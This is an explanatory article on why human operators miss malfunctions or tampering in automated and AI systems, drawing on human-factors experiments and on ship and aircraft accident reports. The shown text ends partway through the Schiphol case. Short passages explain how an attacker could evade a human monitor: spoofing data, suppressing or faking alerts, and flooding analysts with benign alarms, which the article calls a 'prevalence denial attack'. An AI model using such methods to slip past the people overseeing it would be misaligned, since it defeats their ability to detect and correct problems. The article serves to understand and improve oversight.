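# Why people fail to notice that an automated or AI system is under attack or malfunctioning

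## What does an operator have to notice, and how is noticing measured?

Ships, aircraft, chemical plants, cars and a growing share of office software run automatically most of the time, while a person, the operator, stands by to take over if something goes wrong. The operator may be a pilot, a controller, a plant operator, a driver or someone using an AI system. Operators often fail to notice that the system has broken down or that somebody has tampered with it, even with the evidence in front of them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on this problem since about 1950, and accident investigators keep finding it.

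On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cable to the satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna came apart about 52 minutes later. The receiver chirped for one second, displayed SOL and DR on a small screen, and switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering. Wind and sea pushed the ship sideways by about half a mile an hour, while the map on the bridge showed it on its planned track. About 34 hours after leaving port, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue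 came to about $7 million.

The officers on that bridge were supervising a machine that steered the ship. This arrangement, in which a machine acts and a person watches it and steps in when needed, is called supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes it as putting a computer between the person and the process. The computer runs the fast inner loop, reading sensors and moving the rudder or the valve. The person plans, gives the computer its commands, monitors it, discovers when it fails, intervenes, and learns from experience. Sheridan's shorter essay *Automation* lists diagnosing problems as a separate function. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, while diagnosis is working out what is wrong, including whether the cause is a fault or an attack. People who detect a problem often fail to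 diagnose it.

Many AI systems now operate under human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. The paper lists spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's tasks. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

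### Four kinds of trouble

Failures that trigger an alert are the easiest to notice. The system detects the fault and signals it with a light, a horn or a message. The operator still has to perceive the signal and believe it, and operators believe alarms less when most of them are false.

A silent failure triggers no alert, so the operator has to notice its consequences or the absence of something that should have happened. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 experiment in which Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail during simulated landing approaches. The autopilot either went dead or drifted by a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots but only 5 of 216 drifting ones. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice a drifting one. Presumably an aircraft with a dead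 autopilot flies much as before until a gust disturbs it, so at first there is almost nothing to see. Pilots missed fewer failures when the experimenters added a caution light.

Degradation is a loss of performance, often gradual, while the system keeps running. Any single reading may look normal, so the operator has to notice the trend or compare readings with a fixed reference. People also take longer to notice slow changes. In a simulator study by Beringer and Harris that Gawron also covers, pilots reacted within about 1 to 5 seconds when the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly, they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes. Automation can make this worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a controller that keeps correcting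 for a developing fault hides the trend until the fault is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The AI counterpart is model drift, in which a model's accuracy declines over time with no outward sign of a breakdown.

In a falsified-data attack, someone feeds false data to the system, its displays or both. One method is spoofing, which means broadcasting counterfeit signals that a receiver, such as a GPS unit, accepts as real. A clumsy attacker may leave a sudden jump or an impossible value in the data. If the attacker is careful, the display looks normal, and the operator can detect the attack only by comparing the display with something the attacker doesn't control, such as an independent sensor or the view from the window.

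Real cases mix these. The Royal Majesty's receiver sounded an alert, but only for one second, so the failure was nearly silent for every officer who came on watch afterwards. The position error then grew slowly, as in a degradation. The map showed the ship exactly on its track, which is also what a spoofer would have wanted the officers to see, so they could not have distinguished a broken cable from a spoofing attack by looking at the map alone.

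### From cue to action

Six things have to happen between a failure and a useful response. A cue has to exist, and a display has to show it. The operator has to look at it, judge it abnormal, find the cause and act. An older scheme by Curry and Gai, which Gawron summarises, has only three functions, which are failure detection, failure identification and corrective action. The six-step list splits detection into four steps because each can fail separately, and nearly all of them failed on the Royal Majesty.

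The officers relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had parted, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm could provide no cue. The depth of the water did provide one, and according to the NTSB it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. But the depth alarm was still at 0 metres, the setting for harbour, and the depth recorder was off. The letters SOL and DR were on the receiver's screen the whole time. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates off that screen every hour to plot the ship's position, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

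The officers did take in some later cues. The chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and accepted it as that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, reasoning that the GPS put the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Minutes before the grounding, the ship swerved and heeled, and he realized that something was wrong. He took over the steering without knowing why the ship had swerved, so he had detected a problem but not diagnosed it. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar,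 saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

A failure at any of these steps looks from outside like the crew failing to notice, but the remedies are very different. A loud, lasting alarm on the receiver would probably have solved the problem of the unread letters. It is much less clear whether another signal would have helped an officer who was already explaining signals away. Detecting a failure also does not guarantee the right response. In the 1968 autopilot experiment, some pilots noticed the failure but then blamed the wrong axis of control, disconnected the wrong one, or switched off the whole autopilot when only part of it had failed.

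### Hits, misses and false alarms

An accident report can establish that people missed something, but it is a poor guide to how good they are at noticing, because nobody recorded the other voyages on which an officer checked the position and caught an error or raised a false alarm. Even the record of a single voyage can be unclear. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he compared the GPS with Loran-C, an independent radio-navigation system, and found the two about a mile apart. By then the GPS error must have been many miles, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two.

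Experimenters can count every outcome, and signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, gives them a way to use the counts. Each check has one of four outcomes. If there is a failure, the operator either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is no failure, the operator either reports one (a false alarm) or reports nothing (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of failures reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal checks reported as failures. The hit rate alone doesn't measure how well an operator tells failures from normal operation, since anyone can reach 100% by reporting a failure on every check.

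The theory supposes that each check leaves the operator with an impression of how wrong things look. Impressions vary from check to check, following one bell curve when the system is healthy and another, shifted upwards, when it has failed. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of 0 means that the operator cannot tell failure from normal running. A separate measure, the response criterion, is how wrong things must look before the operator reports a failure. An operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 2, and so does one with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms. They can tell a failing system from a healthy one equally well, but the second operator misses half of all failures because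 of a stricter criterion.

People who expect few failures have good reason to be strict. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a failure is present after an odd reading equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier that reading is under failure than under normal running. If failures turn up once in 10,000 checks, the evidence has to be about 10,000 times likelier under failure just to make the odds even. Costs come in as well. If p is the chance of a failure on a given check, the best policy is to report one when

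strength of evidence > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is very good. Consider a monitor, human or automatic, that catches 95% of failures and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal checks, which is a very good d' of 3.97. If 1 in 10,000 checks contains a failure, a million checks contain 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 in 106 of the 10,094 alarms is real, so an operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 99% of the time.

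The same monitor can raise fewer false alarms by tightening its criterion, but it will then miss more. In the table, d' stays at 3.97, the bell curves are assumed to have equal width, and the formula sets the criterion for each of three judgments of how serious a miss is.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Failures caught | False alarms per million checks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
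| About 2,600 times | 95% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 100 times | 80% | about 830 | about 1 in 11 |
| The same | 37% | about 8 | about 4 in 5 |

The bottom row has the fewest errors in total, even though nearly two thirds of the failures are missed. So a high miss rate alone is not enough to conclude that an operator was careless or badly trained. The operator may have judged correctly how rare failures are but treated missing one as less serious than it is.

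Researchers now apply the theory to people who check AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to analyse how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the design of the display both changed how well they caught errors.

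Hit rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a visible failure may have made participants more willing to report a defect (a lower criterion), or it may have led them to read the work more carefully and so raised their sensitivity. To tell which, we would need to know how often they also flagged work that was fine.

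The theory also does not cover operators who never look, because it assumes the operator has an impression to judge. The officers who did not see SOL and DR were not weighing evidence against a criterion. For failures that unfold over time, experimenters therefore also record how long detection takes, as in the autopilot studies.

### Bainbridge's paradox

Bainbridge identified the basic difficulty of supervisory control. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which tend to include emergencies, while taking away the daily practice that would make a person good at them. Bainbridge saw no easy solution. Automatic alarms can watch for rare events, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators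 keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", as the officers of the Royal Majesty did every hour twelve years after she wrote this.

Four terms for what goes wrong recur in the research.

- Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk warrants because it usually works. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this might be why the officers had stopped comparing it with a second source.
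- Automation bias is acting on what the system says, or doing nothing because it says nothing, without weighing other evidence. The second officer trusted the map over his own lookouts.
- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as time spent watching for rare events goes on. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's experiments of 1950, put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when very little happens. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which borrows the idea to study language models, adds that human detection also declines as the signal becomes rarer.
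- The out-of-the-loop problem is the poorer awareness and slower takeover of people who have been watching rather than controlling. Mode confusion, believing that the automation is in a different operating mode from the one it is in, often accompanies it.

All four treat the human as the weak part. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that human factors too readily treats variability in how people work as a liability, when few of its own solutions would work without that variability. The Royal Majesty case gives the objection some support, because the lookouts reported the lights and the white water without any instruments.

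Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people detect failures better when they control a system or when they watch it. In experiments by Kessel and Wickens, which Gawron reviews, people tracking a moving target detected failures faster and more accurately when they controlled the system by hand than when they watched it. Ephrath and Curry tested 15 professional pilots landing a simulator in zero visibility. The pilots were slower to detect a failure on an axis that they were flying themselves, and those were the only failures they missed altogether. Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling by hand helps if the controls carry cues about the failure and the workload leaves the operator free to use them, but otherwise takes up attention that could have gone to looking for the failure. Gawron finds this explanation plausible.

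## Why do people miss failures in automation that usually works?

Laboratory experiments support Rouse's point about workload. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people across two experiments used a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand to stay on a target and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine watched engine gauges and dealt with the malfunctions it detected. Participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

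The two groups began to differ after about 20 minutes. Participants with constant automation caught about 33% of the failures, while those whose automation kept changing caught about 82%. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation kept changing. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them mostly when they had other work to do.

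Steady reliability seems to have mattered more than high reliability. High reliability alone does not explain the result, since some participants in the constant condition had automation that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Perhaps people have a reason to keep checking automation when its reliability rises and falls.

### The first failure

Even with the better routine in that experiment, people missed one malfunction in eight, which would be intolerable in an aircraft or a chemical plant. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the automation fail once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three tasks of the flight simulation, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watching task.

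People doing all three tasks were worse at spotting the single automation failure than at spotting engine malfunctions without automation. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and the same was true of the simple watching task. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late, presumably because the gauges gave them enough to do and nothing distracted them.

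Rarity may partly explain why people miss more malfunctions with automation than when monitoring manually. Someone who handles every malfunction by hand sees many and expects more, while someone using automation sees none until the automation misses one. People would presumably also be bad at spotting a single rare malfunction without automation.

In practice, though, failures are rare when automation is reliable. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, gives the example of a system that fails 0.1% of the time, so that a typical user never sees it fail. This is true of most people who use the system a few hundred times. After 500 uses, the chance of having seen no failure is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. Most such users can't tell from their own experience whether the true failure rate is one in a thousand or zero.

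### Following the machine, or waiting for it

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use automation that gives advice or alerts. They described two forms of automation bias. People make errors of omission when they do nothing because the system is silent, and errors of commission when they follow the system even though it is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students in a flight simulation. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On another six occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students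 followed the bad advice about 65% of the time.

Professional pilots made the same errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire message while every other engine indication was normal. Nearly all of the pilots who got the message shut the engine down. About two thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Such false memories make accident testimony harder to use, because a pilot may sincerely report having confirmed a warning that the other instruments contradicted.

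An attacker can exploit errors of omission by suppressing an alert, and errors of commission by inserting a false one. False alerts may be more useful to the attacker because they get a competent operator to do the damage.

Some people also keep relying on automation after it has started to fail. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a second review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system. Students did not use the system less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, one third kept using it throughout the failure. This result does not show whether those pilots missed the failure or noticed it and kept using the system anyway.

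### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a single explanation for these results. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both come from how people distribute attention. An operator with several tasks tends to take attention away from a task that the automation is handling well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator learns to check that task less, until a failure occurs that only a check would have caught.

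The account fits the 1993 experiments well, since the problem appeared with three tasks but not with one. It also fits pilots' reports. Gawron summarises work by Jones and Endsley on 143 incidents reported to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and its most common cause was distraction by another task, ahead of poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation. Incident reports depend on what pilots noticed and chose to write down, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

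People can miss a failure even when the information that would reveal it is in front of them, so where they look does not fully explain why they miss it. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman put the gauges in the centre of the display, where people were already looking, but people still monitored the automation poorly. Manzey and colleagues later recorded which information people opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Some had opened everything they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and accepted it anyway.

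Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish looking at a display from processing what is on it. Someone who expects a normal reading can look straight at an abnormal one and take in very little. An eye tracker on the Royal Majesty would have recorded officers checking the receiver, although they never took in the "SOL" and "DR" on its display.

One experiment doesn't fit well with the idea that people miss failures simply because their attention moves to other tasks. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, then had them monitor an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. Students who scored high on potential for complacency monitored worse, as expected, but they also steered worse. If they had only shifted their attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better. Complacency scores also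 correlated strongly (+0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure a general tendency to lapses of attention that has little to do with automation.

Wickens distinguishes trust, what people feel about the automation, from dependence, what they do with it, and notes that the correlation between them is often low. People who distrust a system may still have to rely on it because they are overloaded or their employer requires it.

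### Forty minutes of network traffic

Competition between tasks can't fully explain missed failures, because people with a single dull task also get worse at it over time. Most of the classic evidence for this decline, called the vigilance decrement, comes from displays on which very little happens. Security analysts, by contrast, work through busy displays of events that detection software has flagged, nearly all of them harmless.

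*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the decrement also occurs on a crowded screen. At a US Air Force base, 24 volunteers watched simulated network traffic for 40 minutes. The screen listed internet addresses with their port numbers, which identify the channel in use on each computer. Every few seconds a new line appeared at the top and pushed the others down. If the top entry matched one below it in the same column, this counted as an attack signature, and the volunteer had three seconds to press a key.

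In an experiment by Sawyer and colleagues, average detection was 80%, 81% and 80% in the first three ten-minute periods and fell to 69% in the last. In classic vigilance experiments, detection usually declines gradually from early on. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that their own volunteers, who believed they were doing important Air Force work, kept up the effort until they ran out of mental resources. The researchers recommend 30-minute shifts.

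The pace of screen updates affected detection even more than the time on watch did. Volunteers caught 89% of the signatures when the screen updated eight times a minute and 66% when it updated 16 times. They also caught fewer when signatures were rare, detecting 72% when 5% of updates contained one and 83% when 20% did. Detection was worst when updates were fast and signatures were rare, falling from 60% in the first ten minutes to 44% in the last.

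Each combination had only six volunteers, so the fall from 60% to 44% is a drop from 29 signatures caught out of 48 to 21. False alarms stayed below 1% and the researchers did not analyse them further, so the study does not show whether the volunteers became less able to recognise a match or merely less ready to report one. The conditions were also easier than those of real security work. Sawyer and colleagues expect real attacks to make up far less than 5% of what analysts see, and in pilot tests people could not do the task at all at 24 updates a minute, a rate at the boundary between slow and fast in traditional vigilance research.

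The same results suggest a way to attack the analyst. An intruder could flood a network with harmless traffic designed to set off the detection software. Analysts would easily dismiss each false alarm, but the real attack would be a smaller share of what they saw, so they would be more likely to miss it. Sawyer and colleagues call this a prevalence denial attack. They did not test one, but the idea follows fairly directly from the effects of pace and rarity that they measured.

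### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people stop watching what the automation handles, automation that handles more should leave them worse off when it fails. To test this, researchers needed a way to rank automation, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed one with two dimensions. The first is the stage of the task at which the automation helps: directing attention, assessing the situation, deciding what to do, or carrying out the decision. The second is the level, which is how much the automation does at that stage. At the decision stage, it might suggest several options, suggest only one, or act unless the operator vetoes it. The degree of automation is higher when it helps at a later stage or works at a higher level.

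More automation improves performance and lightens the workload while the automation works, but makes the operator's response worse when it fails. Wickens calls this prediction the lumberjack analogy and sums it up as "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". In his explanation, the operator stops watching the process and either misses the failure or notices it without understanding what the automation was doing, and then intervenes wrongly or late.

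The main evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people performed worse after a failure and understood the situation less well. The paper found that the harm was greatest where automation crossed from analysing information to choosing the action.

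Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that this tells us much about real control rooms. In a reply to David Kaber, they accept that the studies in the meta-analysis were reasonably chosen. But they follow the sociologist Charles Perrow in holding that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so data from simple tasks can't be scaled up to them. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from that. They then reported such work, with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, in a 2020 paper named for its result, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

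Laboratory participants typically have an hour or so of practice and no colleagues, while control-room operators have years of training, written procedures and a crew, any of which could make up for being less involved in the task. That is a good reason not to treat the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails, as a law. But realistic simulator studies can usually recruit only a handful of crews, and crews vary a lot, so these studies could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. Researchers in the two settings may also define failure differently. Wickens counts broken hardware, faulty software and automation that merely behaves differently from what the operator expects, and *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a response to later work by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that the concept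 becomes harder to apply as the boundaries of the system widen. On balance, the trade-off looks well supported for one person doing a simple task but unproven for a trained crew.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. As expected, when the automation missed a conflict between two aircraft, students with the lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those with the higher degree.

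Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) found quite different results in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*. Their 192 participants had one or both of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or passing close to each other, but left the participant to act. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts by itself. Each participant encountered one failure. The table compares how many participants missed it with how many missed it in the group that had only the higher-degree aid.

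| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Working highlights helped people catch a failure of the resolving aid, and they caught it 23.6 seconds sooner. But the group with the least automation did by far the worst. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants had come to rely on the highlights to tell them where to look, so they had no reason to inspect a pair of aircraft that wasn't highlighted.

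The two experiments measured somewhat different things. Griffiths and colleagues timed how quickly people dealt with a conflict, while the largest effect in the Bowden experiment was in how many people missed one. Still, the Bowden result counts against ranking systems by degree of automation alone. An aid that directs attention ranks lowest on that scale, yet when it fails silently, the operator loses the cue they were using to find problems. It may be more useful to ask what would still draw the operator's attention to a problem if an aid stopped working.

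### When a miss is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove the operator was complacent. Complacency means checking less than one should, so showing it requires a standard for how often to check. Even an operator who checks at a sensible rate will miss some failures.

Suppose a fault is visible for 10 seconds and then disappears, and the operator glances at the display once every 60 seconds. The fault can begin at any moment, so the chance that a glance falls within its 10 seconds is 10/60, or one in six. The operator misses five faults in six. In general, when glances are brief and further apart than the fault lasts,

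share of faults missed = 1 − (time visible / time between checks)

An operator who checked every 30 seconds would still miss two thirds of the faults. To be sure of catching them all, the operator would have to check every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour, which would leave little time for other work.

Whether checking for faults is worth the trouble depends on how rare they are. Suppose a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours and is visible for 10 seconds. It is then visible for 10 out of every 3.6 million seconds, so any given glance has a 1 in 360,000 chance of finding it. A glance is worthwhile only if the harm from missing the fault is more than 360,000 times the burden of looking. That could be true of a reactor but is surely false of an office printer. Engineering models of monitoring use similar reasoning. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation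 Reliability* (2023) explains that they assume people take in information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it.

The objection weakens much of the evidence for complacency. Gawron quotes the Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition of complacency, which refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An experiment that counts only misses can't show that the assumption was unjustified. The experimenter would also have to record how often people looked and compare that with how often they ought to have looked, given the failure rate and the importance of their other tasks. In the single-failure experiment, for example, participants with automation had less reason to watch the engines than those handling every malfunction by hand.

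Some of the findings are hard to explain as sensible sampling. In the 1993 experiment, a sensible operator would have watched most closely when the automation was constantly poor, but people in the constant conditions did worse than those whose automation was poor only half of the time. Sensible sampling also can't explain why people accept a wrong diagnosis after opening the data that refute it.

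The calculation also changes if the fault stays visible. An operator who checks every 60 seconds will look at a lasting fault within a minute of its start, and after 30 seconds on average. The warning on the Royal Majesty's receiver stayed up for more than 30 hours, so hourly checks were frequent enough to catch it many times. The officers must have looked at the receiver without taking in the warning.

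## How can automation hide its own malfunction from pilots?

In an aircraft, automation can make the signs of a failure harder to see, whereas the monitoring experiments tested whether people noticed a failure that showed on a gauge. As Bainbridge warned, an autopilot can hide a growing fault by correcting for it. An automatic system that acts on a false reading may also behave just as the crew expects for a minute or more.

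### Compensation up to the limit

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours out of Taipei. The plane was a Boeing 747SP with 274 people aboard. When the automation advanced the throttles after turbulence, the outermost engine on the right did not speed up with the others, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out. A 747 can fly safely on three engines, and the airline's manual did not class the loss of one as an emergency.

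With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could not move the rudder. Instead, it held the wings level with the control surfaces on the wings, turning the captain's control wheel to the left as it did so. It could turn the wheel no more than about 23 degrees. The flight data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show what the cockpit displayed.

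| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level | 251 knots |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | About 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left | Falling |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level, rolling right | Falling |
| 10:14:33 | At the limit | 23° right | 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | Captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right | 221 knots |

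For nearly three minutes, the attitude indicator showed the aircraft flying almost level, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The only signs of the coming loss of control were the falling airspeed and the movement of the control wheel. Pilots don't normally include the wheel in their scan, and the captain's hands were not on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

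The attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right during the last 50 seconds, so masking doesn't explain why the captain missed it. He was watching the airspeed indicator, directly beside the attitude indicator. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, without first trimming the rudder, when the aircraft was already banked steeply. It rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two people were seriously hurt.

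The crew then misdiagnosed the problem. All three attitude indicators showed the same steep bank, and the pilots concluded that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had flamed out too, although the aircraft still had electrical power, which dead engines could not have supplied. The NTSB found no evidence that the instruments had failed and concluded that the three engines had kept running.

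### Hands on the controls

The NTSB thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the problem if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the growing correction himself. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in an experiment at Delft University of Technology. The researchers put 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft, and told them the purpose was to judge how realistic the simulation was.

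Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice made the elevator, which controls pitch, less and less effective, so the nose tended to rise. On autopilot, the control column moved slowly forward to hold the nose down. The column reached its stop after 92 seconds, and the aircraft then stalled. No alarm went off for either problem. The researchers timed how long pilots took to say that something was wrong, and asked afterwards what had made them notice.

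| Problem | Flown by | Mean detection time | Range | Most common first cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | 9–39 s | Engine gauge (13 of 20 pilots) |
| Engine failure | Hand | 20.8 s | 8–42 s | Aircraft's motion (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 s | 52–95 s | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | Hand | 69.8 s | 37–92 s | Nose tending to rise (20 of 20) |

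Flying by hand made no difference to how fast pilots noticed the engine failure. They noticed the icing about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, but the difference narrowly missed the study's significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.058). If hand flying had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about 6% of such experiments. The paper calls the result marginally significant, but its conclusion that manual flight improves detection of such problems is a little stronger than the data allow.

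Eight pilots using autopilot noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. The paper suggests that those two had been correcting for the ice without realising it. If so, a person can hide a fault by compensating for it, just as an autopilot can.

Thirteen of the 20 pilots kept their hands on the column while the autopilot flew through the icing. Two of them did not notice the problem until the stall, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off. On average, the hands-on pilots noticed it 23 seconds sooner. Holding the controls may have helped, but the pilots chose whether to do so, and those who did may simply have been more watchful. The benefit also depends on controls that move with the autopilot, which some newer aircraft lack.

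The difference between the two problems fits Rouse's explanation of why earlier experiments disagreed about whether people notice failures better when controlling a system or watching it. The engine failure appeared on a gauge, and pilots using the autopilot had time to look at gauges. No display showed the icing, so pilots could notice it only through the control column or the aircraft's motion. The icing was also much harder to diagnose. Every pilot identified the engine failure, but only six suggested icing as a plausible cause of the other problem. Others blamed a jammed elevator, runaway trim or shifting cargo.

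These times probably overstate how vigilant pilots are in ordinary service, because six of the eight test flights contained a fault and the pilots had every reason to expect trouble. But only one of the pilots was actively flying twin-propeller aircraft at the time, so the others would have found odd behaviour harder to recognise. Many airliners would also have sounded an alert in situations like these.

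### Minus eight feet

Automation can also cause the problem it hides. On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people aboard, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The captain was training the first officer, who was flying, and a third pilot sat behind them to catch anything they missed. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio signals off it. The left one read −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the altimeter treated this reading as valid because it was within its design range.

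The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter. The autopilot in use relied on the right one, which was correct. As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot kept following the glide path to the runway, and as the speed fell, it kept raising the nose to stay on that path.

| Seconds after leaving 2,000 feet | What the crew could see or hear |
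|---|---|
| 2 | The mode display changes to RETARD, and the thrust levers go to idle |
| About 30 | The third pilot says that a radio altimeter has failed, and the captain agrees |
| 60 | The flaps are at the landing setting, but the power does not rise as it should |
| About 75 | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 85 | The nose rises above its usual position for an approach |
| 90 | The frame around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
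| 100 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall, 460 feet above the ground |

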